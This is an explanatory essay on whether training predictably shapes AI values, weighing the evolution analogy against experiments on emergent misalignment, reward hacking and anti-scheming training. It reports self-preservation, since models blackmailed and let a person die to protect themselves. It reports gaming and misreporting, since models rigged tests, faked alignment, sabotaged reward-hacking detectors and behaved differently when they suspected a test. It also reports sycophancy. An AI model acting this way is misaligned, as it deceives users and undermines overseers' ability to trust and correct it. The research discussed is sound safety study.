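Yudkowsky and Soares presented the evolutionary comparison to a much wider audience in 2025, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Robin Hanson, who had debated AI with Yudkowsky in 2008, summarized their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In his summary, they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in other circumstances. They conclude that nobody can predict what today's AI systems will lead to once they are far more powerful, just as nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail.

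In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of the differences that critics raise. They write that language models learn from human text and artificial tasks, not from life in a band of hunter-gatherers. Natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and has a weaker preference for simple solutions. They also say that selection gained only a handful of bits per generation, though mathematical work had already shown that limit to be too strict. They think that even rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly not reproduce human values.

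They argue that these differences make AI more dangerous. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. The human genome was too small to encode how to fake friendship in every situation, so selection produced something simpler, which was people who really were friends, at least some of the time. A neural network can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to appear friendly in one situation after another without being friendly.

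*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, suggests a similar origin for empathy. On this account, early humans predicted others by using their own brains as models of theirs. They came to feel some of what they were imitating, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. A network does not begin with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to do what people do without human feelings, just as robot arms work without blood. They note that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

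This part of the argument relies on differences between evolution and training, though the lesson about contraception relies on similarities. Both could be true. But the story about friendship is a guess about human history, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge, and it can't establish what gradient descent does. The example of drunkenness shows that a model need not share the states it predicts, but not what happens when developers take a network that can imitate millions of people and train it to behave consistently like one helpful character.

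Yudkowsky and Soares also guessed from the same differences that models like Llama 3.1 405B made up for shallow thinking by memorizing a huge number of patterns. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it can carry out only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. By August 2025 they were less sure that this described newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the weakness is much harder to see in systems that prove new theorems. They had expected the gap to close eventually, but it closed rapidly, which shows how quickly inferences from a training method to a model's limits can go out of date.

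### Human learning as the closer comparison

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the book's central step from evolution to AI "barely justified". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised it in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that selection can affect behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Evolution is therefore like choosing the settings of a program that then trains a network, and it's no surprise that the final network has habits nobody could have predicted from the settings. Someone who trains the network directly, and knows the data and the score, is much better placed to predict them.

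They thought learning in the human brain was a closer match, since it also adjusts the connections that produce behaviour. They concluded that "you do get what you train for", because children who grow up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replied that this fails for extramarital sex, which people often have even though they grew up among people who condemned it. Upbringing may shape what people say is right more reliably than what they do. The book's supplement adds that the effects of an upbringing depend on the brain that receives it, so nobody can count on raising an AI like a child.

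*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong essay, compares AI developers to breeders because both decide what to reward. Parents have less control, since human brains reward cruelty, cheating and lying in some circumstances and parents can't switch those rewards off. The essay suggests developers could even reward better behaviour than any person shows.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir argue about how much control training gives people. Simplicia says that evolution gave very sparse feedback. It selected only for which alleles spread, and many different desires could have spread them. Developers, she says, can supply billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far fewer possibilities for what a network learns. She adds that aliens watching early humans could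 have predicted that the humans' descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun.

Doomimir answers that fitting the training examples doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs. The shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly for numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) will probably be right for larger numbers too, but this fact about arithmetic and short programs doesn't show that a network trained to please people will keep pleasing them in new circumstances. Simplicia agrees that training can have surprising results, but thinks people can learn to predict them. So they disagree about how well anyone can predict what a given kind of training will do, which researchers can study directly in AI models.

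### The dispute over chatbots' bad behaviour

The book's supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien" drives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in tests, several models let a person die to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots encouraged some users' delusions.

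Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this behaviour is recognizably human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the far more common good behaviour as something training would produce in any case. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without a specific reason.

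*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, compares AI models' flattery of users to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts. Training often rewarded models for pleasing users, and they seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter that persists even when the user is becoming psychotic. This explanation works whether or not the impulse is alien. It also fits the critics' claim that people get what they train for, since raters did reward flattery, even though it was not what the developers wanted.

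S.K. argued that human-like drives would not be very reassuring, because people have committed genocide. Grok's outburst also required no elaborate attack. According to S.K., someone at the company had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. S.K. did find some habits strange, such as GPT-4o's tendency to bring up spirals. Incidents can't settle this argument, because each side can fit almost any of them to its theory. Experiments are more informative, because researchers can change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

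### What narrow training does to a model

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions about ordinary subjects unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent in some models.

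The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for the flaws in order to teach a security class. The resulting model stayed almost entirely well behaved, so the misbehavior depended on whether writing the code amounted to deceiving somebody, not on the code itself.

Pope had expected that training a model to do something in one situation would mainly make it do similar things in similar situations. That holds here only if "similar" means similarly malicious. Before publishing, Betley's team showed AI researchers a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. This evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training has unpredictable effects. But Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted this effect either, and the model was hostile in a very human way, praising Hitler as an extremist might.

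Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside such models later in 2025. They found a pattern of activity that, in the original training text, was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made a model behave badly, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on another few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. Fine-tuning probably made the model act more like a villain, which is a quick way for a network that already knows about villains to make deceptive code more likely. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, since a genome doesn't contain characters to imitate. Human learning is not a close match either, because people's personalities don't usually change so drastically in response to a few recent rewards, as noted in the essay on selective breeding.

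### Cheating on tests

Training on the insecure code was an artificial setup, but in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, a failure that can arise in ordinary training. Developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by rigging the tests to pass without solving the problem. The team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic knew to be vulnerable to them.

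The model learned to cheat at programming, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated tests, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

The team then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using ordinary conversations. The model behaved well in later tests that resembled conversations, but often continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This counts against Pope's expectation that alignment techniques would mostly keep working when developers found new ways to improve a model, because an important technique worked only in situations that resembled its training data. Soares had warned of this kind of failure, though this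 case was small and involved no leap in ability, and researchers noticed it and found a remedy.

The remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, changing what the act meant changed what the model learned from it. This method has no equivalent in evolution, because what anyone says about an animal's behaviour doesn't affect how well that behaviour spreads its genes. A more familiar precedent is that children don't become liars by lying in a game of bluff.

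### Training that worked

In other experiments, training has instilled roughly what the researchers wanted. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason about written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. They tested the models on 26 sets of tasks unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

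This is much better than one would expect if training had no reliable effect beyond its own examples. But the trained models also generated more frequent remarks about possibly being in a test, and the researchers showed that such reasoning makes covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. Charles Ofria had a similar problem when his digital organisms began to behave differently in the test environment.

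Cameron Tice and colleagues (January 2026) intervened earlier, while models were first learning from text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text described AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training the models as assistants weakened the effect but did not remove it. The choice of data changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, as critics of the evolutionary comparison would expect. The models were small by current standards, and choosing a good answer in a test is easier than behaving well in a long task.

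Earlier work with simpler networks shows how much the choice of training data can matter. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But the researchers had to know that the coin's position was the problem, so nobody could use this fix for a difference between training and use that they had not thought of.

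None of these experiments directly tests Soares's forecast, because the forecast concerns AI capable enough to resist correction. AI has become far more capable since 2022 without the general collapse of good behaviour he described. Soares said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a collapse, but he never specified the levels, so nobody can say whether AI has already passed them.
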